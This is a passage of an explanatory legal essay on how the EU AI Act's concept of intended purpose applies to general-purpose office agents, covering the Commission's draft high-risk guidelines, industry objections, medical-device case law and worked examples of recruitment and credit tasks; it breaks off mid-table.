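# Intended purpose as a control for AI agents that can act in any domain

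## What is an intended purpose, and why does the law classify AI by it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few AI practices, places strict duties on systems it calls high-risk, requires transparency from certain others and leaves most AI alone. How the Act classifies a system depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker declares for it. Software sold for sorting job applications is generally high-risk, while software sold for sorting invoices is not, even if the two programs share nearly all their code.

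Lawmakers took this method from the regulation of physical products, most of which have one use. The method is much harder to apply to the AI agents that companies now sell for almost any office task.

### Agents, models and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with external tools, with little human involvement between steps. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as read a file, send an email or make a payment. The software around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step, until the task is complete. An accounts clerk who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices may set off dozens of these calls to a mailbox, a spreadsheet and a ledger. The same agent could then use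 the mailbox and spreadsheet to rank job applicants.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers none necessary in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The existing rules for models and systems therefore cover it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

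That answer relies on a distinction between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. The Act regulates the two separately. The European Parliament's research service briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the rules for systems depend on the risks they pose, while the rules for general-purpose models depend on their capabilities. Only systems can be classified as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants may therefore be high-risk while the model inside it, which many other products also use, is not.

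The Act also divides responsibility between providers and deployers. *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A firm that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model is the provider of that agent, and the employer who runs it is the deployer. An employer who builds an agent for its own use can be both.

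### The definition and its limits

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's text, that intention comes from the information the provider supplies in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation. A provider who writes a cautious manual but advertises the system to recruiters has therefore declared a recruitment use. Neither the deployer's plans for the system nor its actual behaviour counts towards the definition.

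Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse in this sense need not involve bad intent. An office manager who asks a scheduling agent to pick the three best candidates from a folder of CVs is misusing it. The mention of other systems is especially relevant to agents, which work by calling other software.

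A provider of a high-risk system has to take foreseeable misuse into account when it manages risks, but Article 6, which sets out when a system is high-risk, contains no reference to misuse. In the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first two questions are whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is "as specified by the provider".

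### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6. The product-safety route, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is itself a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or that its provider intends as a safety component of such a product. The route applies only if the product must also pass a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements. The products that Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives as examples include lifts and toys.

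A 2026 amendment to the Act tied this route more closely to what the provider declares. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that a safety function should be an intended purpose of the system, "determined by the provider". A system has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not have a safety function, even when they operate within a regulated product.

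The Annex III route, in Article 6(2), matters more for office agents. Annex III is a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* also sets out:

- biometrics, such as remote identification of people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training, such as the scoring of exams
- employment and the management of workers, such as CV-sorting for recruitment
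- essential private and public services, such as credit scoring and access to public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, the annex lists narrower use cases, and only those are high-risk. Software that books meeting rooms for a personnel department, for example, falls within the area of employment but matches none of the listed use cases. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes a use case as a combination of purpose, AI capability, deployer and the person affected. The Commission can add use cases if it finds that they pose at least as much risk as the existing ones.

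Article 6(3) exempts a system that matches a use case but poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider makes that assessment itself, at least initially. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this could allow what they call "risk hacking", in which companies choose or adjust how they measure risk so that their systems fall into a lower class.

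The incentive is easy to understand from the duties that come with high-risk status. Several of them appear in Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). In outline, the provider must:

- run a risk-management process for the system
- control the quality of the data used to train and test it
- keep technical documentation and give deployers clear instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it
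- complete a conformity assessment before sale, and register the system where the Act requires it
- monitor the system once it is on the market

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one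 harmonised standard, on quality management. Other parts of the Act are already in force, including most of the bans and the transparency rules for systems that interact with people.

### Where the concept comes from

Medical-device law has the clearest older version of this idea. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined intended purpose as the use a device is intended for, according to its maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The AI Act nearly copies this definition and adds technical documentation to the list of sources. The directive also sorted devices into four increasingly strict classes, and an annex provided that a device's intended purpose determined how the classification rules applied to it.

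The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in November 2012. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a machine that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), researchers in cognitive science used it, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. The directive's list of purposes included the investigation of "a physiological process", which is what ActiveTwo does. The Court nevertheless held that a product that investigates a physiological process is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

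Read literally, the list would have made medical devices of products such as toothbrushes and false nails, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, raised a more practical objection that without a purpose test, nobody could market products designed for research. Certification weighs a device's risks against its benefit to patients, and a laboratory instrument has no patients to benefit. But the Advocate General also limited the maker's freedom by saying that a product that by its nature can serve only medical purposes is a medical device, whatever the maker calls it.

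Five years later the Court applied the test to software in *Snitem* (C-329/16). France required special certification for programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of these programs were already medical devices with the CE marking, which shows that the manufacturer declares conformity with EU rules, and that France could not impose a further requirement. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) cites *Brain Products* for the rule that use in a medical context is not enough, and that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical. A program that checks a patient's own data against a proposed prescription for dangerous interactions or excessive doses meets that condition. A program that only stores patient records does not, even if the same doctor uses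 both.

Under the same judgment, when a program combines medical modules with others, only the medical modules need the CE marking, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundaries between the two. This works well for conventional software, in which the dose checker and the appointment book are separate pieces of code. It is difficult to see how it would work for an agent, because the same model handles both invoices and job applications.

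The Court has since made clear that a manufacturer's stated purpose is not always decisive. In *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), decided on 2 July 2026, it considered blank patient wristbands whose promotional material referred to medication safety. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a medical device needs both a stated medical purpose and an objective capability to perform a medical function, and the wristbands had neither. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) reads the objective test as working in both directions, so it should also stop a manufacturer from escaping the rules by deliberately leaving out any medical purpose. It is an open question whether the Court would read a similar test into the AI Act. Even if it did, the test would probably help little in classifying general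 agents, because they are objectively capable of most of the office uses in Annex III.

### Why it suited products with one use

The most practical advantage of classifying AI by intended purpose is that an assessor can do it before a system reaches the market. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so without a stated purpose there is nothing definite to test. A stated purpose makes the work manageable. For example, the provider of a CV-sorting program can collect representative applications, measure how often the program wrongly rejects qualified people, compare the results for men and women, and write instructions for the recruiters who will use it.

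Classifying AI by intended purpose also keeps regulation in proportion to the risk. Gasiola and colleagues point to emotion recognition, which the Act bans in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The technology is the same in each case, but it serves a different interest. The Act imposes no mandatory requirements on minimal-risk systems, on the reasoning that the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit. ActiveTwo's researchers benefited from the same reasoning. A law that classified products by everything they could do would impose the same duties on an invoice sorter and a recruitment tool.

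All of this assumes that the use is known at the time of sale and does not change afterwards. That assumption is safe for a lift controller. The Act does allow for change, but treats it as an event in the life of a product. A "substantial modification" includes an unplanned alteration after sale that modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The 2026 amendment goes further in one narrow category by banning AI systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Annex III has no equivalent, and its use cases still depend on a declared purpose, even though the user of a general agent can switch it from invoices to job applicants by typing a different instruction.

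## What is the intended purpose of an agent sold for any task?

Companies that sell general office agents tend to advertise them for whatever the customer needs. The definition in Article 3(12) does not settle whether such a promise includes the high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, released on 19 May 2026, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently rule out those uses.

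The guidelines will not be legally binding, even in final form, but the Commission wrote them partly for the national market surveillance authorities that will enforce the Act. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls them the clearest indication so far of how those authorities may approach classification.

### The Commission's answer, step by step

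The European Commission explains intended purpose mainly in paragraphs 10 to 13. In paragraph 10 it repeats the Act's definition and distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11 it asks providers to describe the envisaged use clearly, including the system's functions. A provider that intends a system for several contexts should describe them all, to show whether any of them is high-risk, because one high-risk context is enough to make the system high-risk. For example, a system intended to assess the creditworthiness of both companies and individuals falls within the credit use case because it assesses individuals.

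Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have multiple purposes and with general-purpose AI systems. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The starting point is how the provider presents the system in its instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation.
2. If this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk.
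3. This holds "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
4. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples, product positioning or general presentation promote the excluded uses.
5. Providers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

The first step lists more documents than Article 3(12), which mentions neither contracts nor usage policies. The longer list can work for or against a provider, because both a restriction in a usage policy and a contract that promises unlimited use become evidence of what the provider intends.

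Under paragraph 13, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and the market surveillance authorities supervise it. Most Annex III use cases cover systems "intended to be used" for something, and in paragraphs 77 and 78 the European Commission treats that phrase as identical to the intended purpose defined by the provider. If that purpose covers none of the use cases, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III. According to the same paragraphs, the provider has to make the assessment before it puts the system on the EU market or into service, so it must classify a general agent before any customer uses it. An agent sold for any task could be high-risk even if every customer later used it only for invoices.

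Early readers took paragraph 12 to be strict. Smith (2026) stated the strict reading in the paper's title, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. DLA Piper describes the paragraph as creating, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and coherently excludes them. The firm expects such exclusions to be difficult, because many providers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions.

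DLA Piper also argues that users define the intended purpose of tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, because users choose the specific task. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 77, which refers only to the provider's definition. The user's choice can still have legal consequences, because a customer who changes a system's purpose may take over the provider's duties under Article 25.

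### Purpose or capability?

Most of the controversy concerns the third step, particularly the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, argues in *Draft Guidelines ... Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (September 2026) that these words turn the Act's test of purpose into a test of capability. According to BSA, a general-purpose system can serve so many purposes that almost any high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable, and no provider can technically prevent them all. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence containing these words.

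Whether BSA is right depends on how the sentence relates to the one before it. The sentence might add a condition, so that a broadly marketed system is high-risk only for uses that it can perform and that someone could foresee. It might replace the rule about presentation, so that such a use makes a system high-risk whatever the provider has written. Or it might identify the clearest cases under a rule that still depends on presentation.

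"In particular" normally introduces an important instance of a rule already stated, which supports reading the sentence as identifying the clearest cases. A drafter adding a condition would more naturally write "provided that", and one adding a separate ground would write "or where". BSA's interpretation has some grammatical support, though, because the sentence opens with "This will be the case", and "this" could refer only to the high-risk result, not to the conditions that lead to it.

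The rest of the draft, however, makes a pure capability test hard to defend. Paragraph 12 itself ends by telling providers how to describe limits, which would be pointless if limits made no difference. In paragraph 70, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system matches an Annex III use case. Paragraph 77 rules out high-risk status for a system whose purpose includes no such use. The chapter on elections requires that a system be directed towards influencing voters, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The elections example is weaker evidence because that use case is defined by an aim, whereas a system can rank job applicants with no particular aim beyond the ranking. Together, though, these passages show that the Commission did not set out to classify systems by capability.

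The deletion BSA asks for would also achieve less than BSA suggests, because the default rule is in the preceding sentence and would remain. A provider that sold an agent for any office task, with no exclusions, would still be selling a high-risk system. If the Court of Justice interpreted the disputed words as an extra condition, deleting them would make the rule stricter, because a provider could no longer argue that its system is incapable of a particular use.

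BSA's reply to the Commission's consultation in July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), went further. It warns that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with paragraph 90 on combined systems, "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". BSA asks the Commission to take account of contract terms and acceptable-use policies. It also proposes that a system should not count as high-risk if it is presented as general-purpose and clearly described as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. BSA argues that the provider of a general-purpose system cannot meet the criteria when the system is sold, and that a customer who later puts it to a high-risk use should become responsible for it.

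Article 25 offers some support for this, because it expressly mentions general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone changes their purpose. If every such system were high-risk from the start, that provision would never apply. But under paragraph 12 it would still apply whenever a provider excludes high-risk uses and a customer ignores the exclusion. A more serious problem with BSA's alternative is that a company could advertise an agent for all office work, including recruitment, and owe none of the high-risk duties because the product was also good at other things. Article 3(12) counts promotional material as evidence of purpose and contains no exception for products with many uses.

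Abel Dantas defends paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He represents coop.tech, a Portuguese technology cooperative, on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of roughly 180 members that gives the Commission's AI Office technical advice. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are also members. According to Dantas, the large model providers misrepresent the paragraph when they claim that it would make any capable model high-risk. It applies to a system that its provider presents as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit. Such a provider must comply with the rules for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that prevents the high-risk uses.

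Dantas has the stronger argument about the wording of paragraph 12, but Dantas and BSA both assume that a provider must prevent high-risk uses to keep its system from being classified as high-risk. The text does not support this. BSA writes that a system will be high-risk unless its provider "consistently prevents" every high-risk use. Dantas argues that providers can do this, because they already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Paragraph 12 requires the provider to describe the system's limits consistently and to present the system in a way that does not undermine them. It does not require the system to prevent or refuse any use. A provider could therefore satisfy the literal wording without establishing whether it can actually block a use such as ranking applicants, which is a separate technical question.

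Small developers have a different interest in paragraph 12. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) represents small software businesses, many of which build narrow products on another company's model. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT asks the Commission to confirm that classification follows the stated purpose of such a product, whatever the underlying model could theoretically do. It relies on the paragraph's requirement that limits be clear, concrete and coherent. The paragraph protects a company that sells an agent only for reconciling invoices, and a test based on the model's capabilities would remove that protection.

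### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

Paragraph 12 also causes trouble by applying "reasonably foreseeable" to uses inside the intended purpose, when Article 3(13) applies the phrase to misuse, which is outside it. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained in July that this makes the two concepts hard to tell apart. It added that AI systems may adapt after deployment and that nobody can define their applications in advance for every hypothetical scenario.

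The two provisions are compatible if the provider's materials are used first to determine the intended purpose. Misuse is then any foreseeable use outside that purpose. On this approach, a use the provider has properly excluded stays outside the purpose even if customers will probably engage in it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) similarly concludes that foreseeable misuse does not in itself form part of the intended purpose.

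The broader an agent's declared purpose, the fewer uses count as misuse. An office manager who uses a scheduling agent to pick candidates from a folder of CVs is misusing it. Using an agent sold for any office work for the same task is ordinary use, because choosing candidates is office work and nothing in the provider's materials excludes it.

This gives exclusions a consequence that the consultation replies of BSA and ACT do not address. If a provider excludes recruitment in all its materials, ranking applicants becomes a foreseeable misuse instead of an intended use. If it excludes the other Annex III uses as well, its system is no longer high-risk. The Act's risk-management rules require only providers of high-risk systems to deal with foreseeable misuse. A provider could therefore expect many of its customers to ignore the exclusion and have no duty under those rules to do anything about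 it, and the exclusion would not help an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects.

### Three ways to describe the same agent

The effect of paragraph 12 is easiest to see by changing only the description of a product. Suppose that a company sells an office agent that can read files, send emails and edit spreadsheets. It considers three descriptions:

- The website, manual and contract all promise that the agent "does any office work".
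- The website and manual make the same promise, but a clause in the terms of service forbids any use that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.
- All of the company's materials explain that the agent does office work but is not for screening job applicants, evaluating employees, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or deciding who receives public benefits. They exclude the other relevant Annex III uses by name as well, and no advertisement or demonstration shows any of them.

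Promising that an agent can do any task makes it high-risk, because the promise presents the product as broadly applicable and excludes nothing. Screening applicants is clearly feasible for an agent that can read CVs and write a spreadsheet, and some customers will foreseeably try it. The agent is therefore high-risk whether feasibility is an extra condition or only an illustration.

The clause in the terms of service almost certainly changes nothing. If the website also shows the agent shortlisting candidates, paragraph 12 expressly makes the clause ineffective. This is a little less obvious if the website never mentions recruitment, because the company could argue that "any office work" does not promote recruitment. But the limit would still be missing from the website and manual, and the Commission expects it in all materials. A general reference to high-risk uses is also not very concrete,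 since a customer would have to know Annex III to understand what it forbids. BSA reasonably asked for examples of contractual and documentary limits that would be sufficient, but the chapter on general principles gives none.

The concrete exclusion should keep the agent out of the high-risk category, provided the list is complete, but a complete list is hard to write for a general agent. Besides the uses already mentioned, Annex III covers marking students' work, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges research and interpret the law. An agent that handles documents could plausibly do any of these. If the company forgets to exclude insurance pricing, that use arguably stays within the intended purpose, and one remaining use is enough to make the whole system high-risk. The words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" suggest, however, that the company need not exclude uses its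 agent cannot perform, such as identifying people remotely by their faces.

The three approaches discussed above would classify the agent as follows at the time of sale:

| Approach | "Any office work" | Clause in the terms of service | Concrete exclusion in all materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 12, with presentation decisive | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Capability alone decisive | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
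| BSA's July proposal | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The presentation and capability views of intended purpose give different results only when a company concretely excludes high-risk uses. The dispute about the third step therefore matters mainly to companies willing to give up those uses publicly. For a company that wants to keep advertising an agent for everything, paragraph 12 leads to the same result on either view.

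One doubt about the exclusion is whether a company can keep to it in its marketing. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose partly by promotional statements, so a sales representative who tells a recruiter that the agent is good with CVs weakens the exclusion, as does a customer story about faster hiring on the company's website. The company would have to keep its sales staff, partners and advertising consistent with the exclusion for as long as it sells the product.

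It is also unclear whether a written exclusion is enough. In its chapter on elections, the European Commission describes a general-purpose chatbot that falls outside the election use case because it has sufficient safeguards. When a user asks for voting advice, the chatbot replies that it cannot give any. This exclusion is built into the product's behaviour, whereas paragraph 12 refers only to descriptions. The Commission does not explain whether an office agent would similarly have to decline to rank applicants. An authority would presumably be more willing to believe an exclusion that is reflected in the product's behaviour, but the text of paragraph 12 would support a company that relied on its documents alone.

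### Can any purpose describe a general agent?

A more fundamental criticism is that the Commission is asking for something general agents cannot have. In the University of Pavia policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that conventional risk assessment needs a stable intended purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity an assessor can estimate. In Faroldi's view, general agents have none of these.

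A general agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs, which makes its purpose hard to declare. "Helping users" is too broad for anyone to identify specific risks, while a purpose narrow enough to support a risk assessment would misdescribe the product. Misuse is equally open-ended, because an agent can combine individual actions into sequences that its developer never anticipated. Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, whose few misuses an assessor could list, with a coding agent that can do almost anything a computer can. The agent's own actions, such as sending an email or starting a transaction, also affect the probability and severity of harm.

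The Act uses intended purpose first to classify a system and then, if the system is high-risk, to define what the provider must assess. Faroldi's objection is much stronger for the second function than for the first. A vague purpose does not prevent classification under paragraph 12, because the Commission treats a promise to do everything as including the high-risk uses. But the provider of an agent that "does any office work" would then have to identify the risks of using it for recruitment, lending, public benefits, exam marking and every other feasible Annex III use, and would need suitable test data and instructions for each. Paragraph 12 can thus place a product in a category whose requirements the provider cannot realistically meet.

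A narrower purpose can still be accurate, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the use the provider intends, not by everything the system can do. A company that sells an agent only for reconciling invoices describes its product accurately even if the underlying model could also write poetry. Faroldi's dilemma applies to companies that sell an agent for any task. They could list the uses they have assessed, as paragraph 11 suggests, but then they would have to stop advertising the agent for everything else. They could also keep a broad purpose and exclude the Annex III uses. This would mostly remove the dilemma because the Act would no longer require a high-risk assessment, but the agent would be just as hard to assess.

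Faroldi accepts that risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently restricted environments, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated development environment or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. The brief proposes two ways to measure risk there. An assessor could estimate how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible in that environment, or define constraints, such as using only permitted actions, and add up the possible violations, weighting each by its probability. Both methods depend on a closed setting, because the assessor needs to know either what the best behaviour would be or how likely the agent is to break each constraint across the courses of action it might take.

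For general agents, the brief suggests designing systems that can understand legal norms and act on them, much as the law expects of people. That would be a different kind of regulation from the AI Act, and it offers little help to a provider that must classify a product before December 2027. The brief's more immediately useful recommendation is that the AI Office commission an independent study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can apply meaningfully to agents already on sale. Faroldi argues that risk assessment fails for conceptual reasons, which better data or testing cannot fix. A study of real products would show how many are as general in practice as Faroldi assumes.

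### The draft in December 2026

The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026 but, as DLA Piper notes, delayed them to consider earlier feedback. Its consultation on the published draft closed on 23 July. The next day, Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the guidelines would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

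The Commission still has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it adopts a final version. In its September analysis, *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected adoption by the end of 2026. No final text appears to have come out by early December, so paragraph 12 still stands as the Commission wrote it in May, including the disputed sentence. It is not known which requested changes the Commission will accept.

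The Commission could easily make the wording clearer. It could state outright that capability alone does not make a system high-risk, which would answer BSA's main complaint without weakening the rule on marketing. It could also adopt the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry's proposal for sample wording, positive and negative examples, and a checklist of the minimum information a statement of purpose should contain. An example about a general office agent would be especially useful if it showed whether the agent has to refuse the excluded tasks.

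Even then, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 6. The medical-device cases offer arguments to both sides. *Brain Products* made the manufacturer's intention decisive for a machine capable of medical use, which favours a provider with a genuine exclusion. *Diagramm Halbach* showed that the Court will look beyond a manufacturer's claims to what the product can objectively do. If a provider disclaims recruitment but sells an agent fully able to carry it out, either judgment could be cited against it, depending on what its advertising promised.

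## When does an agent's work become a hiring, credit or benefits decision?

Suppose a small wholesaler gives an office agent access to a mailbox, a file store, a spreadsheet and a payment tool. In one afternoon the agent reconciles the month's invoices, files the CVs received for a vacancy, summarises them, names three people to interview and judges whether a self-employed customer can buy on credit. Its tools and permissions stay the same throughout, but the legal position changes several times.

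The Act classifies a system before sale, so the agent's classification does not change from task to task during the afternoon. It is more useful to consider how the Act would classify an agent sold for each task alone. An agent that its provider intends for all five tasks is high-risk if any one of those uses is high-risk.

| Task | Tools | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling invoices | Mailbox, spreadsheet, payment tool | Outside |
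| Filing CVs | Mailbox, file store | Within the recruitment use case, but exempt |
| Summarising CVs | File store, spreadsheet | Probably exempt if the summaries are factual and do not steer the choice |
| Naming three people to interview | File store, spreadsheet | High-risk |
| Judging a self-employed customer's credit | Mailbox, spreadsheet | Probably high-risk if the agent looks at personal finances, otherwise unclear |

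Reconciling invoices matches none of the use cases, because checking a payment against an order does not involve evaluating a person. It is the only task in which the agent moves money, and a mistaken payment could cost the wholesaler thousands of euros. But the size of a firm's possible loss is irrelevant under Annex III, which is about people's rights and their access to things such as work and essential services.

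### From filing CVs to choosing candidates

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission asks whether the activity relates to, or affects, the substance of recruitment. The Commission treats recruitment as everything from the search for possible applicants until someone is hired. It also considers a system to be evaluating candidates if the system appreciably influences the decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

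A small difference in an ordinary writing task can change how an agent is classified. An agent that turns a recruiter's list of duties and qualifications into a job description is exempt. But if the agent works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, because those requirements influence who can get the job. A manager who types "write an advert for a bookkeeper" may not notice that this leaves the agent to choose the qualifications.

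Filing CVs is on the permitted side because of the exemption in Article 6(3), for which a system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding interview times that suit both sides.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by correcting the language of a manager's finished promotion report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of old hiring decisions using anonymised data would qualify.
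- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as giving a benefits official general references to the relevant law.

The European Commission says that the list of four conditions is exhaustive and that authorities should interpret it narrowly. A provider cannot rely on a general argument that its product is harmless, because there is no separate test of risk. The provider must document its reasoning before sale and register the exempt system in an EU database. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can fine the provider.

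In an example almost identical to the filing task, the Commission exempts a system that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, because the system has no material effect on selection. Sorting CVs by vacancy is procedural, but sorting them into "promising" and "other" folders is not, because the Commission does not exempt systems that label material as more or less useful.

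Summaries are harder to classify. The draft's closest example comes from public benefits, where a system that summarises medical reports is exempt if it only summarises and the official reviews the relevant information before deciding. The same rule in recruitment would exempt a factual summary of each CV that a recruiter reads alongside the original. But if 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only three lines about each, the agent's choice of what to mention may decide who gets an interview. The Commission treats "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk, and a summary used this way is hard to distinguish from such a profile.

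Naming three people to interview is a clear case. The draft's first example of a high-risk recruitment system produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters who remain free to overrule it. The provider can't rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) either, because a specific recommendation is not preparatory and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Predicting which people would do a job well is profiling, though grouping them by age or height may not be.

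The exclusion also protects people other than applicants. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions. The third condition would normally exempt it, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

The wholesaler's manager might insist on approving every shortlist, but that would not affect whether the system matches a use case. The European Commission explains why in paragraph 70 of the draft. Human involvement cannot change the purpose a provider intends for a system. Human oversight is also one of the duties that the Act imposes on high-risk systems, so if oversight took a system out of that class, the provider would no longer be required to ensure it.

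Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring someone to check the output.

Some of the Commission's examples seem to conflict with this rule, but they fit if the first question is what kind of output the system produces. The Commission exempts the medical summaries partly because a human reviews them. It also exempts software that summarises a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary. Both systems produce a description, and the reviewer makes sure that the description does not decide the case. A shortlist is already an evaluation, even if the manager reads it carefully.

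### Credit for a self-employed customer

Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. If the wholesaler's customer trades through a limited company, this use case doesn't cover an agent that assesses the company's accounts. The European Commission also excludes an assessment of the owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

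The draft is unclear about whether scoring a self-employed customer, who has no separate company, counts as evaluating a natural person. Paragraph 73 counts sole traders as natural persons in relation to their commercial activity. But according to the example directly below it, a system that scores the owner of a business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data". On that basis, the agent could consult the customer's record of paying invoices but not a personal bank statement. The distinction is weak, because a sole trader usually owes business debts personally, and a refusal based only on business records could hurt the customer just as much.

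The type of credit matters too. The Commission limits this use case to essential services, which include ordinary loans, housing and electricity but not premium credit cards or travel loans. It does not specifically discuss a supplier who lets a business customer pay after 60 days. A provider that wants to avoid high-risk status on this ground has to show the authority that it intends the system only for non-essential services, which would be difficult for the provider of a general office agent.

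In the same chapter, the European Commission says that when a credit-scoring system also serves other purposes, the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk purpose. The provider of the office agent would therefore have to test its credit judgements but not its invoice matching. The same reasoning would presumably apply to recruitment.

### Public benefits and insurance

The wholesaler's agent would not normally come near point 5(a), which covers only systems intended for use by public authorities or on their behalf. A town hall could use an identical agent to assess applications for social housing, and so could a private contractor working for it. In both cases the agent would be high-risk. Point 5(c) would similarly apply if a life insurer used the agent to assess applicants. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line in each use case:

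| Point of Annex III | Test | High-risk example | Example outside the use case |
|---|---|---|---|
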